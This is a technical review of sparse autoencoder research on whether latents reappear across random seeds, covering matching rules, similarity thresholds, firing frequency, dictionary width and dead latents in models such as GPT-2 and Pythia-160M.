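# How firing frequency and dictionary width predict whether a sparse autoencoder latent reappears under another random seed

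## What does it mean for a latent to reappear under another seed?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into parts that a person can read. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it represents each token as a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called the activation vector. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to several unrelated things. An SAE rebuilds the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and many of those directions respond to something a person can name, such as percent signs or adverbs like "often" and "sometimes".

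A latent is the unit that carries one such direction. Researchers label latents, look for the ones behind a behaviour, and switch them on or off. This work is more useful if the latents reflect the model under study rather than the accidents of one training run. A simple check is to train a second SAE on the same model and data, changing only the random numbers that set its initial weights, and see which latents reappear. Many latents reappear, but many others don't. How often a latent fires and how many latents the SAE has are among the easiest things to measure, and both are related to which latents reappear.

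An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the two steps as

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, with $d$ entries, and $\hat{h}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The vector $z$ has one entry for each latent, and its length $F$ is the dictionary width. Row $i$ of $W_{enc}$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$, and $z_i$ is larger when $h$ lines up better with it. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the latent's decoder direction, which the SAE multiplies by $z_i$ and adds to the reconstruction. The two $b$ terms are constant offsets. Training reduces the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$.

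Dictionaries have many more latents than the activation vectors have entries. The smallest SAEs in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), for example, have 8,192 latents for vectors of 512 entries. There are endless ways to combine that many directions into the same vector, and the function $\sigma$ narrows the choice by forcing most of $z$ to zero. In a TopK SAE, the type used for most of the results on seeds, $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest entries on each token and zeroes the others. Older designs instead penalize the size of $z$.

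A latent fires on a token when its entry in $z$ is above zero, and its firing frequency is the share of tokens on which it fires. In a TopK SAE, $k$ latents fire on each token, so the average firing frequency is $k/F$. In the main setting of Gerasimov and colleagues, $k = 64$ and $F = 16{,}384$, so the average is 0.39%, or one token in 256. Doubling the width at the same $k$ halves the average, so frequency and width are not fully independent.

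The seed is the number that fixes the initial weights. The loss has many local minima, so where a training run ends depends in part on where it began. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, fed every run the same data in the same order, so that only the seed differed, and the other two teams did the same. Lim and colleagues note that the shared order probably makes latents easier to match. Two SAEs trained in separate laboratories on separately shuffled data might well agree less than those in the published comparisons.

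### Pairing the latents of two SAEs

The latents of an SAE have no inherent order. If latents 12 and 900 swap places, along with their encoder rows, offsets and decoder columns, the SAE still computes the same function. Latent 12 in one run therefore has no particular relation to latent 12 in another, and comparing latents by index could show no matches between two dictionaries that differ only in order. Any comparison must first find each latent's counterpart in the other run.

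The usual measure is the cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It ignores length, which is appropriate because doubling a decoder direction and halving the latent's activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Most studies compare decoder directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, chose them over a comparison of when the latents fire because they take less computation and capture a latent's effect on the reconstruction. Between two GPT-2 SAEs of different widths, decoder similarity and activation similarity agreed closely when the cosine was above 0.5, with a coefficient of determination of 0.87.

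There are two common ways to choose partners using the cosines. One-to-one pairing gives each latent in SAE A its own partner in SAE B, so that the total similarity across pairs is as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing exactly. Nearest-neighbour pairing matches each latent in A to the most similar latent in B, even if another latent in A has the same partner.

Suppose each SAE has three latents, with these cosines between them:

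| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The nearest-neighbour rule matches both A1 and A2 to B1, and A3 to B3. All three cosines are at least 0.80, so every latent in A seems to have a counterpart. The Hungarian algorithm can use B1 only once. Its best total is 0.95 + 0.40 + 0.90 = 2.25, which pairs A2 with B2 at a cosine of 0.40, too low to count as a counterpart, so only two of the three latents have reappeared. The nearest-neighbour count also depends on whether one starts from A or B. Starting from B, the closest partner of B2 is A2 at 0.40, so the count is again two out of three.

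On real dictionaries, the choice of rule matters much less than the example suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues ran both rules and compared the sets of latents that found a match. The overlap (latents in both sets divided by latents in either) was 0.978. Paulo and Belrose prefer the one-to-one rule on principle, but they also found that the share of matched latents was essentially unchanged under the nearest-neighbour rule. This is probably because the rules differ only where two latents in one SAE have the same nearest neighbour in the other, and Lim and colleagues report that near-duplicate latents are rare in their dictionaries. Nearest-neighbour pairing is also much faster. The Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the width, and in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a single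 comparison of two 65,536-latent dictionaries took a few hours on a multi-core processor.

### The 0.7 threshold and the chance level

A pairing rule always returns a partner, even a poor one, so a pair counts only if its similarity reaches a threshold, usually a cosine of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose found that the cosines of their pairs form two groups, one of close counterparts and one of latents with little in common. They set the threshold on both the encoder and decoder cosines to separate the two groups.

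A cosine of 0.7 is far higher than chance would produce, because almost any two random directions in a space of many dimensions are close to perpendicular. *Random Point Sets on the Sphere* (2015) shows that the angle between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is within $\sqrt{(c \log d)/d}$ of a right angle with high probability, for a constant $c$. In 768 dimensions, the size of the activation vectors in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the cosine of two random directions averages zero with a standard deviation of about 0.036. But a latent is matched with its best partner from a whole dictionary, so 0.7 should be compared with the highest cosine among many random directions. Among 16,384 directions, the highest is roughly 0.14, about four standard deviations above zero, and among 65,536 it is roughly 0.16.

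Quadrupling the width raises the chance level only slightly. The dimension of the activation vector matters more. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derived the chance level from the statistics of random unit vectors and got within 0.03% of measured baselines across 128 to 1,024 dimensions. In a 128-dimensional toy model that Liu trained, average best-match similarity levelled off at 0.73, which was 2.44 times chance, so chance was about 0.30. An average similarity score can therefore mislead when it is reported without the chance level, especially early in training. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that decoder similarity can still be within 1.5% of the random level when reconstruction looks finished.

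The probability that two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine of at least 0.7 is below one in $10^{100}$, so this kind of chance cannot explain a cosine that high.

Real decoder directions are not spread evenly over the space, though, so two SAEs might find similar directions because there is less room for them to differ. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the spread with the effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions that a set of directions makes real use of. It was about 0.80 of the available dimensions for latents that reappear in nearly every run, and between 0.59 and 0.65 for those that reappear in almost none. This unevenness alone has little effect on the chance level. If all 16,384 directions lay at random in a space of about 453 dimensions (0.59 × 768), the best match would average about 0.19.

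Tighter clustering could produce more spurious matches, and two controls address this possibility. Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, which preserves its internal crowding but breaks any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no pair exceeded 0.7. However, the rotation also moves the dictionary out of any region the two SAEs shared, so it cannot rule out that they agree merely because the activations are confined to that region. Gerasimov and colleagues instead trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. The share of latents that reappeared in nearly every run fell sharply over a wide range of thresholds. Lim and colleagues also found that the activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90 across the evaluation tokens, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so most matches at 0.7 are real counterparts.

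Matched latents need not be close copies. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, and a direction at that angle accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. The threshold is also just under $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.707, the cosine between a direction and each of two perpendicular directions it lies midway between. If one seed has separate latents for two things and another seed has a single latent that blends them equally, nearest-neighbour pairing can therefore count both separate latents as having reappeared. The threshold allows this, but the close agreement between the pairing rules suggests that it seldom happens.

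*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Song paper, compared the cosine similarity of latents with their similarity in meaning. For pairs of latents from two SAEs on Pythia-160M, a language model wrote an explanation of each latent, and a language model rated how alike the two explanations were on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine below 0.11 averaged 1.71, those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.12, and those above 0.58 averaged 8.28. Each average comes from only 20 pairs, and the top band is too broad to show whether a pair at 0.7 is as alike in meaning as a pair at 0.95.

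The threshold is a convention. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, for every type of SAE they tried, raising it reduced the number of latents that counted as reappearing, but the types still ranked in roughly the same order. Comparing SAEs at the same threshold is therefore safer than relying on any single percentage.

### Three measures of agreement

The shared fraction is the share of one SAE's latents that have a match in another. Paulo and Belrose use a strict matching rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and count a latent as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on one layer of the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on the much larger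 Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

A shared fraction counts a pair at 0.71 the same as a pair at 0.99, and counts a pair at 0.69 as a miss. It also depends on the exact matching rule, so *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a strict count and a looser one that requires only a decoder cosine above 0.7. With just two SAEs, a shared fraction of 50% could mean that half the latents always reappear and half never do, or that every latent reappears half the time. Paulo and Belrose then trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of an average SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight, compared with 58% when they searched only one other SAE, so some latents that are unmatched in one comparison do appear in other SAEs. In their 2025 preprint, they call latents without a match "orphans".

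Reappearance probability settles the question latent by latent. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, took one as the anchor, and counted for each of its latents how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction within the threshold:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(a_i, a_j^{(s)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

Here $a_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ in the anchor, $a_j^{(s)}$ is that of latent $j$ in SAE $s$, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 (a match in 91 or more of the 95 SAEs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (a match in four or fewer). In their main setting, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The rest fell between the cut-offs, many of them close to the upper one.

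The mean of $\hat{p}_i$ over all latents was about 0.75, which is also the average shared fraction between the anchor and the other SAEs under a decoder-only nearest-neighbour rule. This figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the two teams used different models, took activations from different places in the model, and applied different matching rules. The GPT-2 dictionaries were also half as wide, which by itself tends to raise the shared fraction.

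Few people will train 96 SAEs to apply this measure to one. Lim and colleagues used only three for their main labels and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the others. This label is coarser than it sounds, because a latent that reappears in 80% of runs would pass only 64% of the time. $\hat{p}_i$ also discards how close each match was, because it depends on the threshold.

PW-MCC, short for Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient, does away with the threshold. Song and colleagues define it as the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of two dictionaries:

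$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{F}\left|\cos\left(a_i, a'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

In the three-latent example it is 2.25 / 3 = 0.75. The absolute value makes a direction and its exact opposite count as the same, a convention from older work on signal separation. This suits SAEs less well because, where activations cannot be negative, a latent can push the reconstruction only one way along its direction, and a latent with the opposite direction pushes it the other way.

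Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and present it as evidence that high consistency is within reach. This figure isn't directly comparable to 30% or 42%, because PW-MCC averages the cosines of matched pairs, while those percentages are fractions of latents shared. PW-MCC would be 0.80 if every pair had a cosine of 0.80, but also if three quarters of the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.35. The shared fraction at a threshold of 0.7 would be 100% in the first case and 75% in the second. Two unrelated random dictionaries of 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions would already have a PW-MCC of a little under 0.15. The team also tried a range of training settings and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is nearer to what a careful search can reach than to what a typical SAE will show.

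These measures compare the directions of latents, but two latents with similar directions may not be interchangeable in use. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests this separately on the vision model DINOv2 by comparing how matched latents affect the model's output. A larger share of matched pairs passed at layer 11 than at layer 6.

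## Do latents that fire more often reappear more often?

On average, latents that fire more often are more likely to reappear. Those that fire least often tend to have no close counterpart under another seed, and the few that fire most often nearly always have one. The evidence is mixed for most latents, which lie well between these extremes. One team's averages rise gently with frequency, while another team's plot slopes downward.

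### Similarity by firing frequency on Pythia-160M

Song and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown by firing frequency in the 2025 version of their paper. They trained TopK SAEs with three random seeds, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 20$, on residual stream activations after layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. The training data was 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They then paired latents one-to-one across seeds by decoder direction and averaged the pairs' cosine similarity within each of five ranges of firing frequency.

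| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Cosine similarity (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 ± 0.280 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 ± 0.295 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 ± 0.209 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 ± 0.157 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 ± 0.087 |

The counts add up to 16,263, so the table seems to describe a single pair of SAEs. The missing 121 latents probably never fired in at least one of the two runs.

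Average similarity rises with firing frequency across all five bins. Latents within a bin vary widely, but each bin holds enough of them to make its average fairly precise. The standard error is about 0.025 in the lowest-frequency bin, 0.015 in the highest and below 0.01 in the other three, so sampling error does not explain the order of the bins.

Each bin spans a roughly 22-fold range of firing frequency. From one bin to the next, similarity rises by 0.23, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.08. The first increase is more than twice as large as any other, but it involves very few latents. The third and fourth bins hold 83% of the latents in the table, and similarity rises by only 0.05 between them for a 22-fold increase in frequency.

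The average firing frequency in these SAEs is 20/16,384, or about 1,220 firings per million tokens, which is almost exactly at the boundary between the third and fourth bins. About 78% of the latents fire less often than this. Those in the rarest bin fire at no more than 1/500 of the average frequency.

The rarest latents explain little of the disagreement between the two SAEs because there are so few of them. If we add up each pair's shortfall from a cosine of 1, the rarest bin contributes 2% of the total and the third bin contributes 59%. If the 2,669 latents in the two rarest bins matched as well as those in the third, the average over the whole table would rise only from 0.83 to 0.85.

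### A choice that steepens the trend

A pair of latents has two firing frequencies, one in each SAE. Song and colleagues sort pairs by the lower of the two, reasoning that a latent both runs share should fire often in both. Using the lower frequency makes little difference for close counterparts, which tend to fire at similar rates, but it matters for unrelated latents.

A latent that fires 1,000 times per million tokens may have no counterpart in the other SAE, and the one-to-one rule may then pair it with a latent that fires 40 times per million. The pair goes into the second-rarest bin with a low cosine, although one of its members fires nearly as often as the average latent. This shifts poor matches toward the low-frequency bins even if a latent's frequency doesn't affect whether it has a counterpart.

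Sorting pairs by the lower of their two frequencies could produce much of the rise in cosine across the middle of the table, even if frequency had no effect on whether latents reappear. About one pair in six in this experiment had a cosine below 0.58. If these pairs are unrelated and average 0.35, the rest average 0.91, and both groups have the same distribution of frequencies, with logarithms that follow a bell curve about as wide as the table suggests, then sorting this way gives averages of roughly 0.76, 0.81 and 0.88 in the three middle bins. The measured values are 0.74, 0.84 and 0.89. This rough calculation probably overestimates the effect of sorting, since unrelated partners may still have somewhat similar frequencies, but it makes the middle of the table weak evidence that frequency matters there.

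The rarest bin's low average is much harder to attribute to the sorting rule. The lower of two independent frequencies is at most twice as likely to fall in a given bin as a single frequency is. On the same assumptions, the rule therefore could not bring any bin's average below about 0.75, but the measured average in the rarest bin is 0.51. The most frequent bin's average is also higher than the rule would give, at 0.96 compared with 0.91.

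### Other types of SAE

Song and colleagues found that average similarity also rose with frequency in three types of sparse autoencoder other than TopK (standard, Gated and JumpReLU) on the same layer of Pythia-160M. As with TopK, they sorted each pair by the lower of its two latents' frequencies, but they published these results only as plots, without a table of bins. The JumpReLU latents formed two separate clusters, which the researchers took as a hint that the dictionary contains two populations that differ in how they learn or how consistent they are.

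The types differ more in how many of their latents rarely fire. Standard SAEs had a larger share of latents in the lowest frequency bins, where similarity is poor, which lowered their overall agreement. TopK and Gated SAEs had fewer latents that never or almost never fired. The table gives the overall PW-MCC for all seven types the team trained and the results of a second experiment on the larger model Gemma-2-2B.

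| SAE type | How it limits firing | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token | 0.818 | 0.790 |
| BatchTopK | keeps $k$ latents per token on average over a batch | 0.766 | 0.740 |
| Gated | decides separately whether a latent fires and how strongly | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | BatchTopK with smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones | 0.627 | 0.584 |
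| P-Anneal | a penalty whose shape changes during training | 0.611 | 0.573 |
| JumpReLU | a learned firing threshold for each latent | 0.495 | 0.741 |
| Standard | a penalty on the total size of the activations | 0.474 | 0.572 |

The Gemma-2-2B experiment doesn't test whether latents that fire more often reappear more often, because the team computed only overall scores for this model. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 activations from 500 million tokens, using two seeds, and the best TopK setting was $k = 80$.

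Other teams rank the types differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 76% to 81% of latents in standard SAEs on GPT-2 were stable across seeds, against 50% to 62% in TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between standard SAEs than between TopK ones. The results may conflict partly because a standard SAE can have many or few latents that almost never fire, depending on how it is trained.

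### Stable and unstable latents on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues instead group latents by how often they reappear, then average the firing frequency of each group. They trained 96 SAEs ($F = 16{,}384$, $k = 64$) on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7, using a billion tokens of web text. On held-out text, unstable latents (those with a match in at most 5% of the other seeds) fired on 0.18% of tokens on average. Stable latents (those with a match in at least 95%) fired on 0.44%, about 2.4 times as often.

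These averages have to fit the dictionary's overall average of 0.39%. Unstable latents make up 9.8% of the dictionary and stable ones 52.2%. The remaining 38% must then have an average frequency, in percent, of

$$\frac{0.391 - 0.098 \times 0.18 - 0.522 \times 0.44}{0.380} \approx 0.38$$

The paper also gives a second pair of shares for the same layer and width, 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable, which again yields a frequency of 0.38% for the latents in between. The published averages are thus consistent with the dictionary's mean, and frequency rises with stability as expected, from 0.18% for unstable latents to 0.38% for the middle group and 0.44% for stable ones. Most of the difference is between the unstable latents and the rest. A latent that reappears in half of the other seeds probably fires about as often as one that reappears in all of them.

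On a typical token, about 3 of the 64 latents that fire are unstable and about 38 are stable. If unstable latents fired at the average rate, about 6 of the 64 would be unstable.

Each latent's frequency comes from its own SAE alone, so this comparison avoids the problem of sorting by the lower of two frequencies. However, a few very frequent latents can change an average a lot. If 50 of the roughly 8,550 stable latents fired on 20% of tokens, for example, they would supply 10 of the 38 stable firings on each token, and removing them would lower the stable average from 0.44% to about 0.32%. That would still be well above the unstable average of 0.18%, and Gerasimov and colleagues' plot of individual latents shows the unstable ones bunched at lower frequencies, so a few outliers alone don't explain the difference. The same plot shows that stable latents are more likely to have a very high average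 activation when they fire.

The unstable GPT-2 latents fire on an average of 0.18% of tokens, or 1,800 times per million, which is more often than the average latent in the Pythia-160M SAEs with $k = 20$. An unstable latent on GPT-2 can therefore fire more often than a well-matched latent on Pythia-160M. A cut-off in firings per million doesn't carry over from one SAE to another, so it makes more sense to compare a latent's frequency with its SAE's average, $k/F$. The unstable GPT-2 latents fire at a little under half that average, and the stable ones at about 1.1 times the average.

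### A plot that slopes both ways

In their January 2025 preprint, Paulo and Belrose plotted how often each latent of one SAE fires against its average cosine similarity to its partners in eight SAEs with other seeds. All nine are TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each. They were trained on the output of the sixth MLP (the feedforward part of a layer) of Pythia-160M, over 8 billion tokens of the Pile. The firing counts come from 10 million tokens of the Pile. Colour in the plot shows how many of the eight other SAEs have a match for each latent.

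Paulo and Belrose observe that the latents that fire most often have a match in all eight of the other SAEs, and those that fire least often have a match in none. But they also observe that a significant number of latents without a match fire more often than the latents that all nine SAEs share, and that firing frequency seems to fall as average similarity rises.

The two observations sound contradictory, but they concern different latents. The first is about the two ends of the frequency range, where there are so few latents that the histogram beside the plot needs a partly logarithmic scale to make them visible. The second is mainly about the crowd in between. An invented dictionary of 825 latents shows how both can hold at once:

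| Firings per million tokens | Latents found in all other seeds | Latents found in no other seed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 300 | 300 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0 |

The most frequent latents here are all shared and the rarest are all unshared, as in the first observation. But the typical shared latent fires 300 times per million tokens, while the typical unshared one fires 1,000 times. The five very frequent latents raise the average for shared latents, but it is still only 593, compared with 786 for unshared ones. From the top row to the bottom, the proportion of latents that are shared rises from 0% to 75%, falls to 25%, and then rises to 100%. A straight line fitted to such data could slope up or down, depending on how much weight the few latents at the ends receive.

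If both observations are correct, the real plot must have roughly this shape: agreement is poor among the rarest latents, improves as frequency increases, worsens again through part of the middle, and is high among the most frequent latents.

In the version published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Paulo and Belrose keep both observations and now explicitly call the relationship non-monotonic. They also add a plot that shows the similarities for different seeds in different colours, which makes it unlikely that the pattern is a by-product of averaging over seeds. But the firing frequencies still come from one SAE, and neither version gives a correlation or a table of averages by frequency, so it is hard to say how far agreement falls at middle frequencies or where the fall begins.

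### Why the studies differ in the middle

The two Pythia-160M studies conflict partly because they sort latents differently. Paulo and Belrose sort each latent by how often it fires in the base SAE, so a frequent latent with no counterpart stays at the frequent end of their plot. Song and colleagues would sort the same latent by the frequency of the latent it is paired with, if that one fires less often. If many frequent latents have no match, they will be visible with the first method, but the second will tend to group them with the rare ones.

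This can't explain why the GPT-2 result differs, because Gerasimov and colleagues also use a latent's own frequency and find that unstable latents fire less. But the two studies compare different groups. Unstable latents are only 10% of the GPT-2 dictionary, whereas about 35% of an average Pythia-160M dictionary has no match in any other seed, and a group that large is bound to include many latents of ordinary frequency. Paulo and Belrose's stricter matching rule may also contribute, because a latent's decoder direction can match when its encoder direction doesn't. If this happens more often to frequent latents, some of them will count as unmatched on Pythia-160M but would have counted as matched under the rule used on GPT-2.

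The part of the model each SAE reconstructs may matter too, since the GPT-2 SAEs reconstruct the residual stream and the nine Pythia-160M SAEs reconstruct the output of a single MLP. Each study changes several of these factors at once, so the published results can't separate their effects.

The evidence that latents that fire more often reappear more often is strongest at the two ends of the frequency range. The rarest latents match poorly in both Pythia-160M studies, by a margin too large for the sorting rule to produce, and the most frequent match well. The GPT-2 averages show the same trend, although they compare much broader groups. Around the average frequency, where most latents lie, a latent that fires several times as often as another may be only slightly more likely to reappear, and in the MLP of Pythia-160M it may well be less likely.

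## What happens to latents that rarely or never fire?

The latents that fire least match worst across seeds, but a low firing count can have several causes. A dead latent never fires on the tokens that a study counts. An undertrained latent fires sometimes, but too rarely for training to shape it much. Other latents fire rarely because they detect something rare, and they may detect it very accurately.

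*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a rare latent with an accurate label. The latent fired on 159 of 500,000 samples (0.03%), and its label was a raised hemidiaphragm, meaning that one half of the diaphragm sits too high. The label predicted when the latent would fire with an F1 score of 0.97 out of 1. Across the whole SAE, the study found no correlation between how often a latent fired and how well its label predicted its firing. These scores don't measure whether a latent would reappear under another seed.

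Undertrained latents are easy to mistake for dead ones. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that trains SAEs on artificial data, reports that some latents classed as dead still fire, but far too rarely for the test for death to detect. *SynthSAEBench* interprets this as a sign that the SAEs have settled into poor local minima. A latent learns from the reconstruction error only on tokens where it fires, so one that fires very rarely gets little training signal. In Song and colleagues' Pythia-160M runs of 500 million tokens, a latent that fired once per million tokens throughout training would have learned from about 500 tokens, compared with about 610,000 for a latent of average frequency.

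Studies also use different thresholds for calling a latent dead. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, call a latent dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues mark a latent as dead during training if it has not fired for more than 20 batches of 8,192 tokens, or about 164,000 tokens. A latent that fires at random once per 100,000 tokens on average has about a 19% chance of not firing in the shorter window and almost no chance of not firing in the longer one.

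### Why a dead latent stays near its random start

Training changes a latent by following the gradient of the reconstruction error. Let $r = h - \hat{h}$ be the error on one token, $a_i$ the latent's decoder direction and $w_i$ its encoder direction. The gradients of the squared error are

$$\frac{\partial \lVert r\rVert^2}{\partial a_i} = -2\,z_i\,r, \qquad \frac{\partial \lVert r\rVert^2}{\partial w_i} = \begin{cases} -2\,(a_i \cdot r)\,h & \text{if latent } i \text{ fires} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

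If the latent doesn't fire, $z_i = 0$ and both gradients vanish. A latent that never fires therefore keeps roughly the directions that the seed gave it. Another seed gives different random directions, so a chance match at 0.7 is practically impossible. A latent that fires for a while and then dies keeps whatever it had learned by then.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguish dead latents in a TopK SAE whose encoder score is negative on every token from those whose score is positive on some tokens but never among the $k$ largest. They found that many latents are dead before training begins, because some models have activation entries that are large and nearly constant. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with an initial encoder weight of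 +0.01 on that entry gets 10 added to its score on every token, so it fires whatever the text is. A latent with a weight of −0.01 gets 10 subtracted and never fires.

Simon and colleagues measure this problem with $\gamma$, the size of the average activation vector divided by the size of the variation between tokens. Over 100,000 samples, the probability that a latent starts with a negative score on every one is about $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is one in 100,000 at $\gamma = 1$ and 20% at $\gamma = 5$, and approaches 50% as $\gamma$ grows. More latents die because their scores never reach the top $k$. With identical settings, almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on the protein model AlphaFold 3. The team could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, so large constant entries are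 probably not the main cause of death in the GPT-2 and Pythia studies. A high learning rate can also kill latents during training.

A dead latent can revive without receiving any gradient if other parameters change. In experiments on artificial data, latents that had scored too low to make the top $k$ revived within about 200,000 steps, as the scores of the latents above them shrank. Latents whose scores were always negative could not revive until the SAE's bias learned the average activation, and when $\gamma$ was 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

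Centring the activations by initialising the bias to their average prevents these deaths, and Simon and colleagues' results suggest it would also help different seeds learn the same latents. On artificial data with $\gamma = 40$, centring raised the average cosine between the learned directions and the true ones from 0.38 to 0.97. If two latents from different seeds each have a cosine of 0.97 with the same true direction, their cosine with each other must be at least 0.88. However, $\gamma$ is far lower in GPT-2 and Pythia, where centring changed little.

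### Reviving latents with the leftover error

Most recent TopK SAEs use an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which Gao and colleagues introduced. It gives dead latents a task of their own, which is to rebuild the error that the firing latents leave behind:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert r - \hat{r}\rVert^2, \qquad \hat{r} = \sum_{j \in D} z_j\,a_j$$

$D$ is the set of dead latents with the highest encoder scores on the token, often up to 256 or 512, and $z_j$ is the positive part of latent $j$'s score before TopK can set it to zero. The second term moves these latents' encoder and decoder directions toward what the SAE currently fails to reconstruct. Once a latent scores high enough to enter the top $k$, it fires, counts as live again, and learns from the ordinary reconstruction loss.

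AuxK can greatly reduce the share of dead latents. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that at least 99% of latents were alive in its main runs, which used AuxK. In separate, smaller runs without it, 61% to 83% of a standard SAE's latents were dead on three layers of Qwen3-8B, and 54% to 69% on three layers of Gemma-2-2B. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead without countermeasures. When they used AuxK and initialized each encoder direction to match its decoder direction, only 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents.

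Simon and colleagues point out that a latent with a negative score gets no gradient from AuxK either, because only the positive part of the score counts. On one layer of the protein model ESM3, AuxK reduced the dead share from about 75% to about 25%, where it levelled off. AuxK also leaves out undertrained latents that fire just often enough to count as live. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes a similar loss for these latents.

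The effect of AuxK on agreement between seeds is less clear. Gerasimov et al. and Lim et al. both trained with it, so their results don't show how well the same SAEs would have agreed without it. A dead latent left pointing in a random direction almost never has a match, so reviving it can hardly lower its chance of one. If the firing latents in two SAEs already agree, the SAEs' reconstruction errors should be similar too, and the revived latents will be fitting similar targets.

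But similar targets need not produce similar latents. AuxK trains a group of dead latents to reconstruct the error together, and two groups with quite different directions can sum to nearly the same vector. Which latents revive, and when, also depends on the seed. AuxK could therefore raise the share of all latents that match across seeds while lowering the share of live latents that do. This is because revived latents count as live and may match less often than latents that never died.

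Any effect AuxK has on live latents is mostly indirect. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), the AuxK gradient reaches only the selected dead latents and a bias that all latents share, and changing that bias can alter every latent's later score. At the recorded checkpoints, at most 3 of the 16,384 latents in any run were dead, so few were receiving this gradient.

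### When most of the dictionary is dead

Lim and colleagues report an extreme case in which AuxK didn't keep the dictionary's latents alive. They trained SAEs of 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M for a billion tokens, with $k$ at 64, 128 or 256. A latent counts as stable here if it has a match in both other seeds, and as live if it fires at least 100 times in 1.31 million held-out tokens. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures, assuming that every stable latent is live.

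| $k$ | Never fire | Live | Stable, of all latents | Stable, of live latents | Average firing frequency of live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.17% | 97.3% | 64.2% | 66% | 0.8% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 89.4% | 55.7% | 62% | 1.7% |
| 256 | 69.3% | 21.4% | 3.4% | 16% | 15% |

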